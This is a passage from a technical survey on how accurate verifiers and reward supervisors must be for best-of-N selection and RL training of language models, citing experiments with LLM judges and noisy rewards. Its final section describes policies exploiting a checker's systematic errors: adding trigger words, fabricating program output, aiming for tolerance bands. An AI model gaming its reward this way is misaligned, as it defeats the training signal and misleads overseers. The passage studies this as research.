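| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |

A verifier that is right 70% of the time did much worse here than a vote, which needs no verifier. Flipping 10% of the verdicts gives the same error rates as in the worked example. If the policy had a 20.9% chance of answering each question correctly, the formula's ceiling would be about 70%. The real result is lower because the questions differ in difficulty, and nearly a quarter of them had no correct sample to select.

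Coverage also depends on how much problems vary in difficulty. On the MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage from ten samples if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar gets only 61% from the actual success rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than it would if failures were independent, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B produced a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points predicted by a calculation that assumed independence.

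### When more judges lower precision

When one language-model judge is unreliable, asking several and following the majority works well if their mistakes are independent, but judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight judges on answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. A single judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so if their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 15%.

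*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a panel of nine judges labelling 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi=0.391$, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

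Correlated errors reduce the benefit of extra judges, and under a condition that Iyengar derives, they make the result worse. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the probabilities that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. Using $k$ judges instead of one lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In other words, the vote has to increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

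In Iyengar's example, the policy is right 40% of the time. Each judge accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.75 if it is among the 60% that are convincing, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts all of the convincing ones and none of the others, or 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel accepts that 90% too, and the ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel. But if each judge instead accepts any given correct answer with probability 0.6, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. A higher false positive rate therefore does not by itself show that the panel lowers the ceiling.

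With the real judges, the effect depended on the subject. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, while acceptance of correct ones rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The condition holds for these totals and for 61% of the individual problems. But the average ceiling hardly moved, and success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra judges mostly wasted computation and did little harm. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

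A developer who calculates this gain from average error rates will get it wrong. On GPQA, the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. Using one average for all questions predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 samples, about twice the actual gain.

### Why the best number of samples can be small

Stroebl and colleagues studied unit tests by resampling until a program passed HumanEval's original tests, then using the larger EvalPlus suite to judge whether it was correct. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of this method equals the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so no amount of resampling could have made them match it.

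They found that a weak model's passing programs are wrong more often than a strong model's. In the earlier EvalPlus figures, the tests accepted a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, and Iyengar finds the same pattern, with acceptance rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while another is right 85% of the time and the tests accept 31%. If the tests never reject a correct program, 88% of the first model's passing programs are correct, compared with 95% of the second's.

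If the verifier gives a score rather than only a pass or fail, a developer can partly correct for this by adjusting the threshold for accepting an answer. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9.

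The success formula treats a wrong submission and no submission as equally bad. In software, a bug that passes the tests may do more damage than an admission of failure. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty to a wrong program that was accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show, even though sampling itself carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts is zero.

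It may seem odd that the tenth attempt is riskier than the first, since each one is a fresh draw from the same model. The reason is that the system stops when a program passes, so later attempts happen mostly on hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of problem. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put 58% of problems in an easy group, which the policy solves 87% of the time, and 42% in a hard group, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give:

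| Attempt | Chance of needing it | Chance that the problem is hard, if needed | Ends in a correct program | Ends in an accepted wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the developer should stop after one, and if it is ten times the benefit, they shouldn't use the model at all.

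Real problems don't divide cleanly into two groups, and the best number of attempts varied considerably between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the risk rose only slowly with more attempts, so many more were worthwhile when the penalty for an error was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Still, when errors are serious, a developer should probably limit the number of attempts and let the system stop without an answer.

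### Behaviour near zero false positives

Many verifiers output a score rather than a verdict, so a developer can reduce false positives by accepting only answers with high scores. A stricter threshold also rejects more correct answers. The *ROC curve* shows this trade-off by giving the highest recall $T(f)$ that any threshold can achieve at each false positive rate $f$.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this curve to find the limit for best-of-N and for *rejection sampling*, in which the system keeps drawing samples until one scores above the threshold. Rejection sampling takes $1/s$ samples on average. As the amount of sampling grows, both methods reach the same accuracy on a given problem:

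$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p+(1-p)}$$

This limit is the precision ceiling with $t/f$ replaced by $T'(0)$, the slope of the ROC curve at zero false positives. If the verifier can accept some correct answers without accepting any wrong ones, the limit is 100%. Only the verifier's behaviour at the highest scores matters, because with enough samples the submitted answer always has one of those scores.

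Two made-up verifiers show why cheap measurements don't reveal this limit. Both accept 90% of correct answers at a false positive rate of 10%, and they behave identically at all looser thresholds. At stricter thresholds, verifier A loses correct and wrong answers in equal proportion. Verifier B can lower its false positive rate to 0.5% and still accept half of the correct answers. For a problem with $p=0.2$, rejection sampling gives:

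| Average number of samples | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.7 | 32% | 32% |
| 3.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 9.6 | 69% | 96% |

A developer comparing the two would see no difference up to 3.8 samples. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever accuracy a developer observes up to some budget, some verifiers consistent with it later rise to 100% accuracy and others fall to 0%. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases with $f$, accuracy can't fall, but it may still stay where it is or rise to 100%.

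The same pattern appeared with real verifiers. On one GSM8K question, with answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples and differed only with more. Rejection sampling also beat best-of-N at the same average number of samples, though the advantage disappeared as that number grew.

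The theory may also explain why accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment began to fall after about 400 samples. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if the ROC curve is not concave. That happens when answers with the highest scores are wrong more often than those scored just below them. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' own explanation.

### What a labelled pilot can predict

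*ROC-n-reroll* shows that accuracy at small sampling budgets cannot be used to forecast accuracy at larger ones, but a developer with labelled answers can measure the verifier's errors directly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) estimated the benefit of resampling from a single round of verdicts, for 144 pairs of policy and verifier. The estimates predicted the actual gains well, and better with ten attempts than with three. The two results are compatible because these verifiers only accepted or rejected answers, which means their threshold was fixed. With a fixed threshold, $t$ and $f$ determine the limit, and one labelled round is enough to estimate both.

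Estimating a very small $f$ takes more work. To be 95% confident that a verifier accepts no more than 0.2% of wrong answers, a developer would have to test it on about 1,500 labelled wrong answers and see it accept none. The rate can also differ between problems, and then one overall figure isn't enough.

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses such a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per problem, to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how correlated errors are. It then applies the success formula to each way of dividing a budget between models, samples and verifier calls, and picks the best. On new problems from seven benchmarks, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. SPLIT only has to rank the options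 correctly, which is easier than predicting their exact success rates.

SPLIT's forecasts have a more mixed record. With a simulated accept-or-reject verifier, it predicted success at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for extending a fitted curve. With real programming tests, its advantage shrank to 0.6 points. When the system submitted the highest-scoring patch on SWE-bench Verified, the fitted curve was more accurate, with an error of 1.6 points compared with SPLIT's 3.3. SPLIT's forecasts there depended heavily on what Iyengar assumed about the highest scores, a sensitivity that *ROC-n-reroll* predicts. One assumption made the prediction 5 points too high, and another made it 7 points too low.

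The pilot also has to resemble the real task. A combined score from several weak verifiers chose correct answers on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, well above the 81% the judges reached. On GPQA, the same score reached only about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge. SPLIT assumes that samples for one problem are independent, so near-duplicate answers could distort its results.

### How much the policy limits selection

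If the policy almost never writes a correct answer, selecting one means moving a long way from what the policy normally produces. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, put a limit $\beta$ on this shift. They call $\beta$ "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the probability that one of $N$ samples is correct. For each submitted answer, take the probability that the whole system produces it and divide by the probability that the policy alone does. The average of this ratio may not exceed $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the system must behave exactly like the policy. The best accuracy that any selector could reach within the limit is

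$$\min\left(1,\;p+\sqrt{p(1-p)(\beta-1)}\right)$$

This reaches 100% at $\beta=1/p$, which is 5 for a problem the policy solves 20% of the time and 50 for one it solves 2% of the time. For the 20% problem and the verifier with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, their formulas give:

| Shift limit β | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with this verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 61% | 15 points |
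| 3.85 | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
| 5 or more | 100% | 69% | 31 points |

At first, a looser limit raises both accuracies, but the gap between them widens. Once $\beta$ passes $1/s$, which is 3.85 here, this verifier has nothing more to offer. The gap then grows until $\beta=5$ and stays constant. A stricter verifier, one that accepts fewer answers than the policy gets right, behaves differently in the middle range, where a looser limit narrows the gap. The final gap is

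$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}J\right)$$

which is 0.31 in this example, so the final accuracy of 69% is the precision ceiling once more. Mukherjee and colleagues confirmed the shape of these curves with Qwen3 models. The larger policy had a smaller final gap because it was right more often to begin with. Improving the policy therefore helps selection twice, by making correct candidates more common and by making the verifier's acceptances more trustworthy, provided the verifier's error rates don't get worse.

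Training can also shift what the policy produces. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards accepted answers and penalises drift from the original policy. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best trained policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling would give. The same ceiling may therefore apply to training. But their proof is about an ideal optimum, which keeps accepted answers in their original proportions. Actual training can favour some accepted answers over others, including wrong ones.

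## How accurate must a supervisor be for training?

Random errors can do less damage in training than in selection. If the supervisor accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time and a right answer 80% of the time, the right answer gets a higher average reward. Repeated updates can then keep moving the policy towards the right answer long after best-of-N selection has stopped improving. In theory, a supervisor only slightly better than chance is accurate enough. Experiments with artificial random errors partly support this, but real supervisors' errors are seldom random.

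### Why the sign of J matters

Rad and colleagues, who presented their theory at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, start from GRPO's advantage: the reward minus the group's mean $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. With random errors, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. In a large group, both have the same mean subtracted and the same $\sigma$, so the average difference between their advantages is

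$$\frac{(1-\text{FNR})-\bar r}{\sigma}-\frac{\text{FPR}-\bar r}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $J$ is Youden's J.

If 80% of the policy's answers to a problem are wrong, a supervisor with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 accepts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of them, so $\sigma=\sqrt{0.24\times0.76}=0.43$. Since $J$ is 0.7, the gap is 1.64, with correct answers averaging +1.31 and wrong ones −0.33. A perfect supervisor would give $\sigma=0.4$ and a gap of 2.5. The imperfect supervisor still pushes the policy in the right direction, but about a third less strongly.

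In the simplest version of the theory, the policy can write only one right answer and one wrong answer to a problem. If $p$ is its accuracy and $\eta$ the learning rate, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is positive, falls towards zero if $J$ is negative, and has no tendency to move if $J=0$. If $p$ is exactly zero, accuracy stays at zero because the policy never writes a correct answer for the update to reinforce.

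Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the eventual outcome. The change in speed can be large. In this equation, the example supervisor needs about 60% more updates than a perfect one to take the policy from 20% to 90% accuracy, and about four times as many to take it from 90% to 99%. With a perfect supervisor, $\sigma$ shrinks as the answers become uniformly correct, which enlarges the advantages, but $\sigma$ stays near 0.4 if the supervisor keeps rejecting a fifth of the correct answers.

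### Flipping verdicts on purpose

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, with groups of eight and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

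| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Training switched from raising accuracy to lowering it at the point the theory predicts. The claim that training with a noisy supervisor can eventually reach the same accuracy as training with a clean one is less secure, because every noisy run finished below the clean run. Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to show where accuracy would settle.

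Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how random errors are grouped. They trained policies on MBPP's short Python problems, with partial credit for each test passed. For every problem, the policy wrote 16 programs. At a rate of 10%, the researchers flipped single verdicts, all verdicts on one program, one test's verdicts for the whole group, or every verdict in the group. These are the final validation scores, roughly the percentage of tests passed:

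| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Every verdict in the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All verdicts on one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Single verdicts | 85.2 | 86.4 |

All four kinds of flip change a program's average reward in the same way, so $J$ can't explain the differences between them. The differences may come from how GRPO computes advantages. Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1 become −1, +1, +1, −1. If this happens 10% of the time, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Flipping verdicts separately can reorder the programs within a group, and GRPO then normalises the altered rewards. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the ranking is tentative.

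Plesner and colleagues ran the whole-group flips more often. Averaged over two late evaluations, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20% and lost two points at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that a 20% rate is harmless. At 40%, the best score fell by 8.3 points. At 50%, the trained model still beat the untrained one, probably in part because the researchers left a penalty for missing code blocks intact.

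Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, without a drift penalty, and flipped the rewards for every answer to a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped, which gives a $J$ of 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped.

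Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping rewards for individual responses to do little harm. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite for code, but the two teams used different algorithms and tasks. Tolerance for flipped rewards also varied with the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of questions were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

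A further experiment weakens the high scores as evidence about supervisors. Lv and colleagues replaced the answer checker with a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the policy kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of room to answer. This reward ignores the answer, so it can't teach the model which answers are correct. Most of the rise from 5% must therefore have come from bringing out what the model could already do, and a poor supervisor may be enough for that.

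### Why more computation may not close the gap

Supervisor errors may do more than slow learning, because extra computation does not always make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, also presented at ICML in 2026, added false positives and false negatives when training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Sampling more answers per problem did not close the gap in accuracy, and the returns to extra samples diminished sharply.

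This is good evidence against using more samples instead of a better supervisor, but it doesn't cleanly refute Rad and colleagues. In their equation, the gap $J/\sigma$ doesn't depend on the number of samples. Larger groups make each update less noisy, but once they are large, only more updates can compensate for a lower $J$. Even then, the last part of training can take several times as long, so a run with a fixed training budget can end before the model catches up.

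A penalty for drifting from the original model can make the loss permanent. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse an idealised version of GRPO in which each round finds the best trade-off between advantage and drift. If $p_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, their result amounts to

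$$\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

Every round starts again from the original odds, so the size of the advantage gap limits how far the policy can get. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always lower the accuracy at which this process settles, however long training lasts. Repeating the calculation for the example supervisor, with an original accuracy of 20%, gives:

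| Penalty strength β | Final accuracy, perfect supervisor | Final accuracy, example supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 50% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The permanent loss is serious under a strong penalty and negligible under a weak one. Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion when they add a KL penalty to their own equation.

Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, while others measured small losses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They also left out the usual clipping of updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

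### False positives or false negatives?

The GSM8K study found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Rad and colleagues found the reverse at a $J$ of 0.3. Their own formula suggests how both could be right, because $\sigma$ depends on how often the policy is correct. These are the advantage gaps for their two supervisors at three levels of accuracy:

| Policy's accuracy | Gap with FNR 0.7, FPR 0 | Gap with FPR 0.7, FNR 0 |
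|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 1.26 |

A supervisor's rarer verdict carries a strong signal if it is always correct. That verdict is acceptance when the policy is usually wrong and rejection when the policy is usually right. The coding policy started at 12.8%, so false positives should do more harm there. False negatives may have done more harm on GSM8K, which is easier, although a model with 0.5 billion parameters might not solve most GSM8K problems.

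The effect is weaker in practice than in the table. With groups of eight and 20% accuracy, the supervisor that makes only false negatives accepts nothing in 61% of groups, and the two gaps become 0.73 and 0.61. Rad and colleagues link their result to the slow final stage that false negatives cause, but that slowdown puts the supervisor that did better in their experiment at a disadvantage.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of rejecting correct outcomes and accepting wrong ones separately, but their design can't show which error is worse for training. They decided at random, once per group, whether to apply each error. When only one error was applied, all rewards in the group became equal and the policy learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore left the distribution of updates unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite this study to support favouring precision, but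 the study's revised version says that its experiments don't establish that preference.

### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that RLVR is robust to errors. They began with a dataset from earlier work. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B model had produced its labels, and a checker had judged them all incorrect. In a sample of 20, eight were correct, because some problems had several valid answers and the checker had missed some equivalent forms.

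Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then removed every label that a symbolic checker or GPT-5 matched to one of those answers. This excluded 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They found no correct labels in a final sample of 100.

Training the same model with GRPO on these wrong labels gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than rewarding any answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. When given several attempts per problem, the model trained only on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

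Using random whole numbers as labels did even more damage, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. An answer rarely matches a random number, but when exactly one answer in a group of 16 does, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so most of the training signal may have come from these chance matches.

A wrong label causes systematic rather than random errors. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives the wrong answer used as the label 30% of the time. The supervisor then rejects every correct answer and accepts 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.375 for that question. If half of the questions are like this and half have correct labels, the overall $J$ is still about +0.31, even though the reward favours a wrong answer on every mislabelled question. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise concludes that overall error rates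 can explain training only when errors are random flips.

Zhu and Kang argue that the random flips used by Lv and colleagues are a poor model of real supervisors, which give the same answer the same verdict each time. The criticism is fair, but the measured losses are closer than the opposing conclusions suggest. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, GRPO lost a little over three points with half its labels wrong. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ. Still, the dispute is partly about whether to compare a model trained on noisy verdicts with one trained on clean verdicts or with the untrained model.

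The evidence on human errors is more worrying for developers. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original.

### Judges of different accuracy

Real judges don't err at random, so the best way to learn how accurate they must be is to train with several of them. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with their own *VerifyBench*, a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Li and colleagues. It contains 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong one. Because the correct and wrong responses are equal in number, $J$ equals twice the accuracy minus one.

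Yan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using different judges to compare its answers with the references. The outcomes in this table follow Gupta and Joshi's summary:

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | worse than before training |
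| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | better |

A judge with a $J$ of 0.62 should have improved the policy if its errors were random, so either the errors followed a pattern that training reinforced, or the judge was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark. Yan and colleagues attribute the damage to biased rewards. Judges also depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the benchmark falls from 92.0% to 74.4%, which is lower than the accuracy of a judge that made the policy worse.

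These results do not establish a general threshold between 81% and 92%. On open-ended requests, Lv and colleagues found that a policy trained with a 75%-accurate reward model did almost as well as one trained with an 85%-accurate model, while one trained with a 65%-accurate model did much worse. The weakest reward model also gave good and bad responses nearly the same score, so its low accuracy may not be the only reason its policy did poorly.

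Recall alone also does not predict how well a judge will train a policy. Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python interpreter with judges that predicted whether each test would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1, close to the 90.0 from real execution, while one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 70.4. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. These results come from one run per judge, and precision also depends on how good the policy is.

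### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the supervisor's error rates, arithmetic can remove the average effect of random errors. The *backward correction* replaces a reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the example supervisor, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct answer then receives an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong answer averages 0, the same as under a perfect supervisor. The corrected rewards vary widely when $J$ is small. With both error rates at 0.4, they are +3 for an accepted answer and −2 for a rejected one.

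GRPO's normalisation would undo this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after normalisation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this correction and a *forward* one, which needs only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by using a small model to recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the researchers added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data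 and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

These methods correct for average error rates but don't identify which verdicts are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong labels, and it still didn't consistently improve on plain GRPO. It made one model significantly worse on the database questions. Correcting the labels themselves did work.

### Can random rewards teach anything?

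The theory predicts no learning at $J=0$, but an influential experiment seemed to show a great deal. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers in *Spurious Rewards*, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same unrelated rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

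Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping. Random rewards raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping may not limit increases and decreases equally, and the imbalance can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in a style resembling code, which may happen to work well on these problems.

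A second group suspects that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and that the model's general strength matters more, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

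Contamination seems to best explain the size of the gain, because it accounts for both the difference between model families and the weak result on AIME 2025. It doesn't explain the gains in other families, so clipping or model strength may still play a part. To check whether a supervisor helps, a developer can also train with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, then test on problems newer than the model. If training with the supervisor doesn't clearly beat both, there is little reason to think the policy learned from its judgments.

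## What happens when the learner can exploit the supervisor's errors?

A policy can learn to cause a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones, which depend only on whether an answer is correct. If a checker wrongly accepts every answer with a certain property, the policy gets more reward by giving its answers that property, and the false positive rate rises during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this by planting errors in an otherwise exact checker.

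The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. A program can generate any number of these sums and compute the correct answers, so the researchers could measure true accuracy and the checker's error rates at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each of 64 new sums per step.

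One planted error made the checker accept any answer within 10% of the true value, which for the sum above means anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were within this tolerance, so the FPR was close to 1. The answers in a group then earned equal rewards, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled well below the level the policy reached with the exact checker.

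| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B, final accuracy | OLMo3-7B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |

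Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so they still improved a lot when trained with the tolerance. But it lowered their final scores by 16 and 39 points compared with the exact checker, while accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered them by 3 and 6. The tolerance also reduced OLMo's coverage. With 16 attempts per sum, OLMo solved 75.8% of the sums before training and 70.4% after training with the tolerance.

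Youden's J can't explain why accuracy fell almost to zero with "python" as the trigger. The tolerance and the two word rules never reject a correct answer, so J equals 1 − FPR and can't be negative. If the errors were random, they could therefore stop accuracy from improving but couldn't lower it.

### Why a stricter tolerance did worse

Egashira and colleagues also halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. This stricter checker had a lower FPR at the start of training, but its FPR still rose to nearly 1. The policies, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than with the two-sided tolerance.

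Their explanation is that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the correct answer is 79.637, the checker accepts anything from there to 87.6, and the policy can only approximate the answer. An answer of 79.6 fails and 83 passes, so the safest target is near the middle of the range, about 5% too high. With the two-sided range, the middle is the correct answer. The one-sided checker therefore rewards the policy for aiming at a wrong answer, even though it accepts fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one.

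### Conditional advantage

Answers containing "Certainly" or "python" always passed, but the "Certainly" trigger led to a plateau and the "python" trigger led to collapse. The policies used the two words differently. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output. One of these answers gave about −33.05 for the sum above.

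Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from an exact checker. Suppose a group has two correct answers with advantage +1 and two wrong answers with advantage −1. If "Certainly" appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If "python" appears only in the other wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1.

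They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
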